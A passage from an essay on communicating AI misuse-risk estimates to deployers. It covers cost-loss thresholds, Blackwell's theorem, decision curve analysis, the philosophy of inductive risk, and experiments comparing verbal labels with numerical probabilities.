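| 0.80 | 30.0 | 39.6 | 32.8 | 29.1 |

Warnings are as useful as probabilities to users whose own ratio equals the cut-off. Users with very low or very high ratios do worse by obeying the warnings than they would with no forecast. When there is no warning, the event still happens 7% or 13% of the time, depending on the cut-off. A user with a ratio of 0.05 who noticed this could avoid doing worse by protecting every time, but the warnings would then make no difference to them.

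Yes-or-no forecasts usually name whichever outcome is more likely. As Carter notes, this assumes an average user with a ratio of 0.5, far above any that Richardson lists. The UK's severe weather service set the cut-off for its early warnings even higher, at 60%. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith consider this too high by the ordinary rule, since severe weather usually threatens losses much larger than the cost of preparing. They suggest it might be justified because people don't always heed warnings. In a simple model where people are more likely to heed warnings issued at a higher cut-off, the best cut-off is about 58%, even if preparing is very cheap.

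Using labels instead of probabilities does not always make decisions much worse, however. Carter compared ways of using five-hour forecasts of cloud height at Seattle, with a table of costs for aircraft taking off and landing. Users who worked from probabilities had expenses equal to 10.3% of the losses they could have protected against. Those who acted on the most likely of five categories did only slightly worse, at 10.9%. But those who prepared for one category worse than the forecast, to be safe, had expenses of 13.2%. If deployers respond to a vague label by adding a safety margin, the margin may do them more harm than the vagueness does.

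### When more detail cannot hurt

The mathematician David Blackwell proved a general result about this in 1951 and extended it in 1953. Suppose you can produce a coarse report from a detailed one without knowing anything else about the world, for example by sorting probabilities into "High" and "not High". Then a person who uses information correctly will do at least as well on average with the detailed report, whatever they have at stake, because they could always turn it into the coarse report and act on that.

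Blackwell also proved the converse, that if neither of two reports can be produced from the other, some people will do better with one and some with the other. This is usually true of two labels with different cut-offs. For the model at 0.36, A does better with a cut-off of 0.5 and B with a cut-off of 0.1, so we can't decide which label is better from statistics alone.

The result holds only if users know how reliable the report is, draw the right conclusion from it and choose their best action. Experiments are needed to establish whether real people do this. The detailed report must also take no extra time or effort to read, which isn't true of a 186-page Risk Report. The result also requires that nobody else changes their behaviour because of the report, as an attacker might. Finally, the label must contain no information that the probability leaves out. "ASL-3" indicates which safeguards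 Anthropic uses, so a developer that replaced it with "0.36" would be withholding something useful. Even if all these conditions hold, the detail may be useless to a particular user, as it was to A when the cut-off was 0.5.

Reliability is the condition most open to doubt. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1977 that perfectly calibrated probabilities are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts at every cost-loss ratio, but that badly calibrated ones can be worth less at some. If dangerous uplift were real in only 8% of the cases to which an evaluator assigned a probability of 0.36, B would pay 4 to avert an expected loss of 3.2. Murphy found that probabilities kept their advantage at most or all ratios even when they were moderately unreliable.

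Users can also correct for consistent errors if they have a track record. When American forecasters began publishing rain probabilities across the country in the mid-1960s, the meteorologist Edward Epstein thought, in Wilks's account, that a stated 50% might mean anything from 20% to 80%. By 1980, half a year of forecasts provided about 12,000 cases to check, and people could take the stated probabilities at face value. Evaluators of uplift have little track record to check, so they are much closer to Epstein's position in the 1960s.

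### Decision curves in medicine

Doctors have the same problem when they use a statistical model to decide who needs a biopsy. Patients who fear cancer may want one at a 5% risk, while patients who fear the procedure may wait for 25%. Decision curve analysis, which dates from 2006, compares models across the range of reasonable thresholds. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, emphasise that researchers can apply it to a set of patient records without collecting data on costs and preferences.

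The method uses the threshold itself to work out how much a patient minds each kind of error. Someone who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk, but no lower, is willing to have nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. One unnecessary biopsy therefore counts as one ninth of a cancer found. More generally, at a threshold t, it counts as t/(1 − t). The net benefit of a model is

(cancers found − unnecessary biopsies × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

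Suppose that 200 of 1,000 men have cancer, and that a model puts 600 of the men above a 10% risk, of whom 180 have cancer and 420 do not. The model's net benefit is (180 − 420/9)/1,000, or about 0.133. The net benefit of giving everyone a biopsy is (200 − 800/9)/1,000, or about 0.111, and that of giving nobody one is 0. Using the model instead of giving everyone a biopsy is as good as finding 22 more cancers per 1,000 men with no additional unnecessary biopsies. Repeating the calculation for other thresholds gives a curve. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling its axes "benefit" and "preference".

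Comparing net benefit can show which model to use when ordinary measures of accuracy leave that open. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the method's statistics, gives the example of two models for prostate cancer. One was better at separating men with cancer from men without it, but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't choose between the models from those two facts, but can by comparing their net benefit curves across the relevant thresholds. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* extends the method to outcomes with more than two categories, so it would suit estimates that distinguish several sizes of uplift.

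An evaluator could use decision curves to compare a label with a probability for every deployer at once, without asking any of them about their stakes. Finding enough cases would be difficult. Medical researchers have hundreds of patients whose biopsies showed whether they had cancer, while evaluators have a few dozen models at most and often never learn whether the uplift was dangerous. For now, evaluators could try the method on harmless tasks, checking small trials against larger ones.

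### When to wait for another test

A deployer can also postpone its final decision and ask for more evidence. With a perfect test, each deployer would restrict only if the uplift was real, so its expected loss would be 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. That is 2.16 less than A's current expected loss of 3.6, and 2.56 less than the current loss of 4 for each of the other two. No test could reduce their expected losses by more than that.

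A realistic test is worth less, by an amount that depends on the deployer. Suppose a larger trial would flag 90% of dangerous models, but also 20% of harmless ones. A flag would raise the probability of dangerous uplift from 0.36 to about 0.72, and a clean result would lower it to about 0.07. A would restrict access after a flag, and B would open up access after a clean result. On average, the trial saves A about 1.43 and B about 0.75. A test has value only if some result would change what the deployer does, so this trial is worth nothing to Deployer C, which would restrict access at either 0.07 or 0.72.

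A trial with the same false-alarm rate would change Deployer C's mind only if it caught more than about 98.5% of dangerous models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how quickly such requirements grow in red-team tests, where testers send a model prompts designed to make it misbehave. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, which is close to Deployer C's ratio of 99.

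Suppose an unsafe model would fail on 1 prompt in 100, and an acceptable model would fail half as often. The regulator would need 915 independent prompts without a failure before approving a release. If the unsafe model would fail on only 1 prompt in 10,000, the regulator would need 92,097. Uplift trials measure people's success rather than a model's failures, so these numbers do not apply to them directly. But the eight-week laboratory trial had only 153 participants, and a publisher of weights should not expect a trial of that size to justify releasing a model by itself.

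Testing also takes time. If costs and losses build up evenly over a model's useful life, a trial that takes half of that life is worth half as much as one with immediate results, or about 0.38 to B. Newer models may come out before the trial ends, as happened to Anthropic.

A deployer's best choice while it waits for a test result depends on whether it can reverse that choice later. Suppose a perfect test will take a quarter of the model's life, and B puts the probability of dangerous uplift at 0.08, just below its threshold. If B restricts the model during the test, it loses 1 over that period and a further 3 if the result is bad, for an expected loss of 1.24. If B leaves the model unrestricted and withdraws it after a bad result, its expected loss is 1.04, so it should leave the model unrestricted.

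Deployer C cannot withdraw its weights once it publishes them. At a probability of 0.008, also just below its threshold, publishing immediately has an expected loss of 3.2, while holding the weights back until the test result arrives has an expected loss of about 1.02. Deployer C should therefore wait, although the simple rule would have let it publish. While such a test is pending, it should hold back at any probability above about 0.0025, a quarter of its original threshold. A less reliable test would lower the threshold by less.

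## Should the evaluator draw the line or only give the probability?

The cost-loss rule lets each deployer find its own threshold, but someone still has to supply the probability. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether a scientist can report a probability without first judging how bad a mistake would be. If that is impossible, an evaluator who reports a probability of 0.36 has already made part of the deployers' decision. The dispute is about inductive risk, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong when you accept or reject a hypothesis.

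### How sure is sure enough?

People had long pointed out that values influence which problems scientists choose, and that scientists have biases like everyone else. Richard Rudner thought these points proved little, because critics could reply that the choice of problem comes before the science and that good scientists keep their biases out of it. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he looked for a value judgment inside scientific reasoning itself ("qua" means "in the role of"). His argument has four premises:

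1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.

Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but would not need to be as sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was enough.

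Researchers make this judgment when they choose a significance level. They often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time, though Rudner quotes a statistician's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. In the invented trial, with 100 people in each group, a test at the 5% level would miss a true rise from 3% to 6% more than four times in five. An evaluator who reports "no significant uplift" from a trial of that size has accepted, perhaps without noticing, a high risk of missing a real doubling to keep false alarms rare.

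### The physician and the veterinarian

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability that the whole batch is free of active virus. A physician wants to know whether to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The probability may be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, because how bad a mistake would be depends on what the vaccine is used for. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is safe, the physician gets bad advice, and if the scientist rejects it, the veterinarian does.

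The strictest standard is wrong for every deployer with less at stake, so applying it to everyone does not help. If the evaluator called every model above Deployer C's threshold of 0.01 dangerous and everyone obeyed, Deployer A would restrict a model with a probability of 0.02, giving up 4 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.2.

According to Jeffrey, the scientist can solve this problem either by giving everyone the same probability or by making a separate decision for each user. In the invented example, the evaluator could send 0.36 to all three deployers, or tell A to go ahead and B and C to hold back. To make separate recommendations, the evaluator must know what each deployer has at stake, which is hard when anyone can read the report.

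Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and even with one, the calculations would be hard in practice. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them. Evaluators of uplift can ignore this last difficulty because they advise on particular decisions rather than state laws, but the other two affect them directly.

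### Is stating a probability a way of accepting one?

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p. Accepting this second hypothesis also requires a value judgment about whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view.

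Part of the objection has a good answer. Suppose the evaluator finds two statistical models equally plausible, and one gives a probability of 0.30 and the other 0.42. The evaluator can report the average, 0.36, which takes into account the doubt about which model is right. A deployer with fixed losses and no further test to wait for would make the same choice knowing only the average as it would knowing both estimates.

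Brown, in *For Values in Science*, a survey of the later debate, accepts that doubts about doubts may matter less and less in practice. But he points out that different methods also give different probabilities, and someone has to choose a method. In the invented trial, three people succeeded without the model and five with it. Suppose an evaluator began by thinking that AI probably makes little difference and almost certainly changes success by less than a factor of about 2.7. That evaluator would put the probability that the model at least doubles success at about 0.10. An evaluator who was equally unsure but began with a doubling as the best guess would put it at about 0.44. Deployer A, with a threshold of 0.40, would stay open in the first case and restrict in the second.

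Choosing a starting assumption takes judgment, but not necessarily moral judgment. An evaluator who doubts that AI helps much because earlier trials found little effect is making a judgment about facts, while one who adopts the same assumption because a high estimate would delay a launch is letting values distort the evidence. *Inductive risk* (Dressel, 2022) similarly concludes that an ideal scientist who reasons with probabilities need not make moral judgments in a way that undermines value-free science, but sometimes should. Deployers who distrust the evaluator's assumption can replace it with their own if the report gives the number of successes in each group.

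### The same slides, counted three times

Rudner and Jeffrey mostly wrote about the end of an investigation, when someone has to draw a conclusion from the evidence. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argued that scientists also risk error when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Readers of the final probability may never learn about those earlier choices.

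Douglas's main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers on three occasions. The differences and ratios below are calculated from the counts in Douglas's table.

| Count | Tumours, no dioxin | Tumours, middle dose | Difference | Ratio |
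|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, original study | 9 of 86 | 20 of 50 | 30 points | 3.8 |
| 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 16 of 86 | 27 of 50 | 35 points | 2.9 |
| 1990, for the paper industry | 2 of 86 | 9 of 50 | 16 points | 7.7 |

In 1990 seven pathologists, using new standards meant to make classification clearer, still disagreed so much that they had to vote. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, which may lead to weak regulation and harm to the public, while one who treats them all as cancers may burden industry with unnecessary rules. Douglas argues that pathologists who can foresee these consequences must weigh them, as anyone must consider whom their mistakes might hurt.

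She thinks values help scientists decide which errors to risk, but that wanting something to be true is never evidence that it is. Her argument has little force where the chance of error is tiny, or where an error would affect nobody outside the field.

Hiding which rats received dioxin, the usual safeguard against pathologists favouring one side, could not work here because the higher doses caused liver damage that was visible on the slides. Graders in an uplift trial may have the same problem if they can recognise AI-written plans by their style. Of the three counts, the strictest gave the smallest difference but the largest ratio, so a strict grader could make a model look safer when uplift is measured as a difference and more dangerous when it is measured as a ratio.

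### Hedged statements and fixed scales

A pathologist could avoid choosing by recording borderline growths as borderline. Betz (2013) generalizes this strategy in *In defence of the value free ideal*. He argues that scientists can give a range, report how the result changes under different assumptions, or make it conditional on a stated assumption, whereas critics such as Douglas assume they must give plain answers. If scientists cannot support even that, they can say they do not know. Douglas had objected that a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and that someone has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which nobody hesitates to rely on.

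He wants this because, if experts' moral views shape their findings, a few experts end up setting goals that elected institutions should set. His model is the guidance for Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report authors. Under that guidance, authors should give full probability distributions only when their understanding supports them. Otherwise, they should give a rougher estimate or report that a process is poorly understood.

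But a claim can be too weak to be useful. "Dangerous uplift cannot be ruled out" is almost impossible to refute, but it doesn't help Deployer B, which should stay open at a probability of 0.05 and restrict at 0.36. Brown argues that hedging always trades usefulness for certainty, and that the right balance depends partly on values. He cites the philosopher Kevin Elliott's principle that scientists should not leave a decision to others when their own judgment could help.

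Evaluators can avoid much of this trade-off by reporting the probability under several assumptions. They could report about 0.10 under the most sceptical assumption they considered, 0.36 under the one they prefer and 0.44 under the most worrying. Deployer B would then know that restricting is at worst about as good as not restricting, while A would know that its decision depends on the assumption. This works less well as the number of choices grows. Six choices with two options each produce 64 results, and an evaluator who reports only five must choose which ones to include.

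Advisers also can't always choose how to report. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele revives Rudner's conclusion by generalising his first premise. Even if advisers need not accept or reject hypotheses, they have to communicate their results in a required form, and fitting their beliefs to that form can take a value judgment. Suppose a developer's form offers "below 10%", "10% to 40%" and "above 40%". An evaluator whose estimate is very close to 40% has to decide which way to err, and that depends on which mistake would be worse.

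A finer scale greatly reduces this problem. Rounding to the nearest percentage point changes a probability by at most 0.005, so it can raise a deployer's expected loss by at most 0.005 times its potential loss, or 0.05 units for Deployer A. In the earlier example, the label "not High" raised B's expected loss by 10.4 units. Steele's argument is therefore much stronger against labels than against percentages, at least when the evaluator has a fairly definite probability to report. An evaluator whose evidence supports only a wide range would still have to make a substantial choice if required to report a single number.

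### Choices inside an uplift study

Evaluators make many choices before they have a probability to report. A reader with a detailed report can undo some of them, but not those that determine what evidence exists.

| Choice | Can a reader change it afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Starting assumption about likely uplift | Yes, using the number of successes in each group |
| Size of uplift that counts as dangerous | Yes, using those numbers or exceedance probabilities for several sizes |
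| What counts as success | Only if someone can regrade the attempts |
| Participants | Partly, if results are separated by skill, but not for types of people who did not take part |
| Baseline | Only if the trial had a control group for each baseline |
| Effort to draw out the model's ability | No |

The definition of success can matter as much as the starting assumption. Suppose graders in the invented trial found four borderline attempts in the group with AI and passed two of them. The probability of at least a doubling would have been below 0.2 if they had failed all four, leaving three successes in each group, and above 0.5 if they had passed all four. Evaluators can at least report how many attempts were borderline. If the attempts contain information too dangerous to publish, a second evaluator could regrade them in private.

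If the evaluator discloses the baseline, readers know which question the trial answered, but not what the answer would have been with a different baseline. Similarly, a trial with beginners may be useful to B, whose service is open to anyone, but A may learn little from it about the trained scientists it serves. In choosing whom to test, the evaluator is partly choosing whose decision to inform. Rudner himself thought that choices about which question to study were weak evidence that science itself involves value judgments, but they still determine which deployers get a useful number.

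The hardest choice to reverse is how much effort to put into capability elicitation, the attempt to get a model to perform as well as it can. If the model fails after a week of effort, readers can't tell what it would have done after a month, however much the evaluator discloses. Testers can try better prompts, add tools, train the model further or give participants more practice. Each of these takes time and money, so the evaluator has to decide when to stop, and that depends on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous ability.

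The evaluator can still include this doubt in the probability. Suppose they estimate a 25% chance that better methods would raise uplift above a doubling if the methods they tried did not. The probability of dangerous uplift is then 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52, which is enough to make A restrict. The 25% is a guess, but a deployer can replace it if the evaluator reports it. Leaving it out would mean assuming that attackers will never find better methods than the testers did.

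*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, and have outside experts review them. The assumptions it lists include that evaluators have considered every important way of causing harm, that success at the stand-in task is necessary for success at the real one, and that the elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, particularly if evaluators get more access to the model than attackers would. They also want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Someone would have to decide how high that is, which is the question Rudner raised.

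Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines how such choices disappear from view when developers turn test results into public statements. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a persuasion score of "Medium" because its text results "marginally" crossed into medium risk, although its voice results were low risk. Samadi acknowledges that public documents have to compress their evidence, but argues that readers should be able to trace the steps from test to label, including what the developer compared the model with and whether safeguards were on. Readers could trace this label because OpenAI published the separate results, but they could not have learned from the label alone that it depended on a marginal text result.

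### Who should make the last judgment

Brown reports a near consensus among specialists that science should not aim to be free of values, and the choices made in an uplift study give that view some support. Evaluators cannot decide when to stop testing without some idea of how bad a mistake would be. But that does not mean they should also decide how much risk each deployer ought to accept, and Brown grants that leaving a decision to others is sometimes best. Evaluators have to choose the grading rules and how much effort to put into elicitation because nobody can do so afterwards, whereas a deployer can compare 0.36 with its own threshold after receiving the report. So Jeffrey may have been right about the physician and the veterinarian even if he was wrong that scientists can avoid value judgments.

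John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, gives another reason to separate estimating the probability from drawing the line. He treats inductive risk as a matter of what scientists owe the people they communicate with, and argues that Rudner's kind of argument does not apply to public communication. A published system card is public communication, and its readers may include one deployer with a threshold of 0.01 and another with a threshold of 0.40. An evaluator who advises a single deployer in private is more like a physician with one patient, and can reasonably ask what is at stake before choosing how long to test and what to recommend.

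Douglas's strongest objection to leaving judgments to others is that scientists have authority. People act on what scientists say, so scientists share responsibility for foreseeable harm from their errors. An evaluator who knows that a small cloud host will skim the report and carry on as before has a reason to add a recommendation to the probability and state the stakes it assumes, for example "restrict if your loss from missing dangerous uplift would be at least three times the cost of restricting". At a probability of 0.36, that is sound advice for B and C, and it lets A, whose loss is only two and a half times its cost, stay open.

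## Do people decide better with numbers or with words?

Giving every deployer the same probability helps only if readers understand it and act on it sensibly. Researchers have tested this by giving some people numbers and others words, then comparing what they understood or chose. The participants were mostly students, volunteer forecasters, military officers and members of the public, and the topics were weather, climate and foreign affairs. Some of the results apply more than others to someone deciding whether to release an AI model.

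### What readers take a word to mean

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Deployer A in the invented example should stay open at 20% and restrict at 80%.

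Ten years later, a similar phrase may have contributed to the Bay of Pigs disaster. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the invasion about a 30% chance of success. Their written report to President Kennedy said it had "a fair chance". The report's author expected people to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

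Kent tried to fix the problem with a table that gave each phrase a range. His first version had eleven phrases, but he cut it to five because he decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The lowest, "almost certainly not", meant about 7%, give or take 5 points. That range includes Deployer B's threshold of 10%, so B could read the phrase exactly as Kent intended and still not know what to do.

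In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 of the policy officers who read their work to give a percentage for phrases such as "probably" and "serious possibility". For "probably", 90% of analysts and 86% of policy officers answered within 10 points of the most common answer, but only about half of each group did so for "serious possibility". Policy officers also tended to assign lower probabilities to the phrases than analysts did. The questionnaire offered only multiples of ten, so it could not show whether anyone would distinguish a 1% chance from a 4% chance, as Deployer C would need to.

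For years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has used a published table that defines terms for likelihood as numerical probabilities. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and assign probabilities to the terms. The answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when people had the definitions in front of them.

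The participants in that study came from one university, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), but the result held up in a nationally representative American sample in 2012 and in 25 countries in 2014. According to a summary of this work for the IPCC (2016), the public in every sample read the terms as much closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. The scale itself may explain part of this, because someone who misreads a term that means 95% has much more room to guess too low than too high. Even so, if readers treat Anthropic's "very low" in this way, they will think the risk is higher than Anthropic meant.

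In the 2014 study, Budescu and colleagues also randomly assigned people to see the IPCC's sentences either with the table of definitions or with the range printed beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Printing the range in the sentence brought readers' interpretations closer to what the scientists meant. Defining "low" in a glossary is better than leaving it undefined, but a developer should also repeat the number wherever the word appears.

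### How much accuracy rounding loses

A label leaves out some of what the forecaster knows, even if everyone understands it perfectly. Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much is lost, using data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

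Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecaster's percentage to the middle of the verbal category it fell into and checked how much accuracy this lost. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table shows how much worse the average score became after rounding. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

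| Categories after rounding | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, on the official US intelligence scale | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

Rounding forecasts to seven carefully chosen categories makes most forecasters only slightly less accurate. Rounding to two or three categories, which is closer to what AI developers publish, reduces accuracy much more, especially for the best forecasters. The percentage increases in their error scores look enormous partly because those scores were already so low. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen has an error score of 0.0004. Rounding the 2% to 25%, the middle of the lower of two categories, raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as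 high.

When ordinary forecasters gave probabilities below about 14% or above 86%, rounding them to the middle of the category slightly improved the score on the median question, though it made the average worse. Rounding probably helped because many of these forecasters were too sure of themselves. It made superforecasters less accurate even at these extremes, so the precision of their small probabilities was informative. A publisher of model weights, whose threshold may be around 1%, needs precise small probabilities more than anyone else, but can rely on them only if the evaluator is unusually good at producing them.

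Friedman and colleagues compared numerical forecasts with rounded versions of the same numbers, rather than with the judgments of people who had used words from the start. The forecasts were also made, on average, only 76 days before their questions closed. But the results suggest that people don't need to be mathematicians to use fine distinctions. Practice and an hour of training in probability predicted how finely forecasters could usefully divide the probability scale, while education and numeracy did not.

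### Salting the roads

The most direct evidence on decisions comes from an experiment in LeClerc's 2014 thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which copies the cost-loss problem almost exactly. In the experiment, 304 students managed a town's roads for 120 simulated winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The threshold probability, above which salting saved money on average, was therefore one sixth, or about 17%. Students who managed their budgets well won a few real dollars.

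All the students saw a forecast of the overnight low, and one group saw only that. A second group also saw a computer's recommendation on whether to salt, a third saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a fourth saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". LeClerc calculated how much each student's choices would cost on average, compared with the best possible choices.

| Information | Average avoidable cost per day |
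|---|---|
| Forecast alone | $330 |
| Forecast and recommendation | $293 |
| Forecast and percentage | $223 |
| Forecast and frequency | $205 |

Students given either kind of probability did significantly better than those given the forecast alone, but students given the recommendation did not. This is surprising, because the recommendation was the best label these students could have had. The computer used the correct 17% threshold for their stakes, so anyone who followed the recommendation every day would have had no avoidable cost. But students often ignored it. LeClerc had told them that the computer considered the costs and the uncertainty, but not what rule it used. In a 2012 paper, Joslyn and LeClerc reported that people did best when they had both the recommendation and the probability.

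These figures are for students who saw fairly accurate forecasts first and less accurate ones later. For students who saw the less accurate ones first, the format made no significant difference, and their decisions remained worse even after the forecasts improved. If an evaluator's first few estimates prove inaccurate, readers might benefit little from later ones, even if those are more accurate.

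Seeing probabilities also did not stop the students from taking risks. On days that called for salt, those who saw percentages failed to use it 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the forecast. They still did better overall because they rarely wasted salt on safe days (10% of the time, compared with 30%) and probably took their risks on the less dangerous nights. Psychologists have often found that people who must choose between a small certain loss and a larger possible one prefer to take the risk. A deployer deciding whether to restrict a model faces the same choice. If its threshold is 10%, a reported probability of 20% may feel reassuring even though it is above the threshold, so its staff need to work out the threshold before they see the estimate.

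### Ways to misread a number

Numbers can mislead too, and uplift estimates are likely to for several reasons. One is that they can be reported as either a ratio or an absolute change. In 1995, British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. In absolute terms, the risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues have linked the scare to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the following year.

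Righetti's estimate for lone attackers could cause the same problem. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. A headline could accurately call that "almost seven times higher", which sounds alarming, or "less than one percentage point higher", which sounds trivial. A deployer needs the absolute change to calculate its expected loss.

Very small probabilities are hard to convey in either format. According to research LeClerc reviews, people sometimes treat a probability near zero as no risk at all. But they can also give a small probability too much weight, especially if someone describes it to them once. People who learn about a risk from experience tend to underestimate it, because most of the time nothing happens. A developer that has released ten models without a disaster may underestimate the risk for the same reason.

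Words are even worse for Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons, which ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, but both fall in the lowest of seven equal categories, which runs up to 14%, so the same word would describe both. For probabilities this small, using the same denominator at both ends helps. "Between 1 and 400 in 20,000" is clumsy, but it makes the size of the gap clear.

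Readers may also not know what a percentage is a percentage of. In a 2005 study, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in New York and four European cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 30% of days with conditions like these. New York was the only city where most people chose this answer. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day, and the second most common was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

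"A 36% chance of dangerous uplift" is easy to misread. Readers could think it means that 36% of users would succeed, that success would rise by 36%, or that the model would help 36% of attackers. The evaluator means that among 100 models with similar evidence, they would expect about 36 to at least double the success rate. That wording is longer, but in LeClerc's experiment the frequency format worked at least as well as the percentage. It also exposes a weakness in the estimate, because the 100 models are mostly imaginary. An evaluator has no collection of similar models like the thousands of similar days a weather forecaster can look up. Readers also need to know who the users are, what task they attempted and what resources they had without the model.

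### Does a number look more certain than it is?

Intelligence agencies have often defended using words by arguing that numbers look too scientific. One textbook author asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. If decision-makers mistake a guess for a measurement, they may act too boldly or stop looking for better evidence.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) compared how probabilities given in words and in numbers affected the decisions of American national security officials and people recruited online. Participants read about proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Some saw probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others saw the equivalent number, such as 65%. They rated their support for going ahead, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point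 scales.

Numbers made people more cautious, contrary to what the critics feared. Among 1,458 people online, support for going ahead was 0.45 points lower with numbers than with words. Among another 199 officials, who read only the hostage story, support was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words, and those given numbers were also more willing to wait. But in the main group of 208 officials, support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily have been chance. Numbers do not generally seem to make readers reckless. It is unclear whether the extra caution is an improvement, because these stories had no right answer, and a deployer that restricts a harmless model also loses something.

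False precision can still mislead readers about the estimate. In the invented trial, the evaluator's 0.36 would have been about 0.10 or 0.44 under different starting assumptions, so the second decimal place means very little. "About 35%" would lead all three deployers to the same decisions as 0.36 and would look less like a measurement. Most people round this way without being told to. About three quarters of the forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were multiples of 5%. Rounding to the nearest 5% is harmless for most purposes near the middle of the scale, but near 1% it would remove all the information Deployer C needs.

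### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Telling people how uncertain a figure was only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source, in five experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020. The 5,780 participants read facts about topics such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell mostly when it was stated in words, and numerical ranges had little effect. These results are relevant to developers who worry that readers will trust them less if they publish a wide range or a probability that sounds like a guess.

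In LeClerc's experiment, stating the uncertainty seems to have raised trust. Students' average trust in the forecasts, on a five-point scale, was 2.6 with percentages and 2.8 with frequencies, compared with 2.1 for the forecast alone and 2.2 with the recommendation. A forecast of 35°F looks wrong if the temperature falls to 31°F, unless it also gave a 20% chance of freezing. Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues likewise argue in *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support* that probabilities can increase the trust of both emergency managers and the public. They recommend showing the possible impacts alongside the probability.

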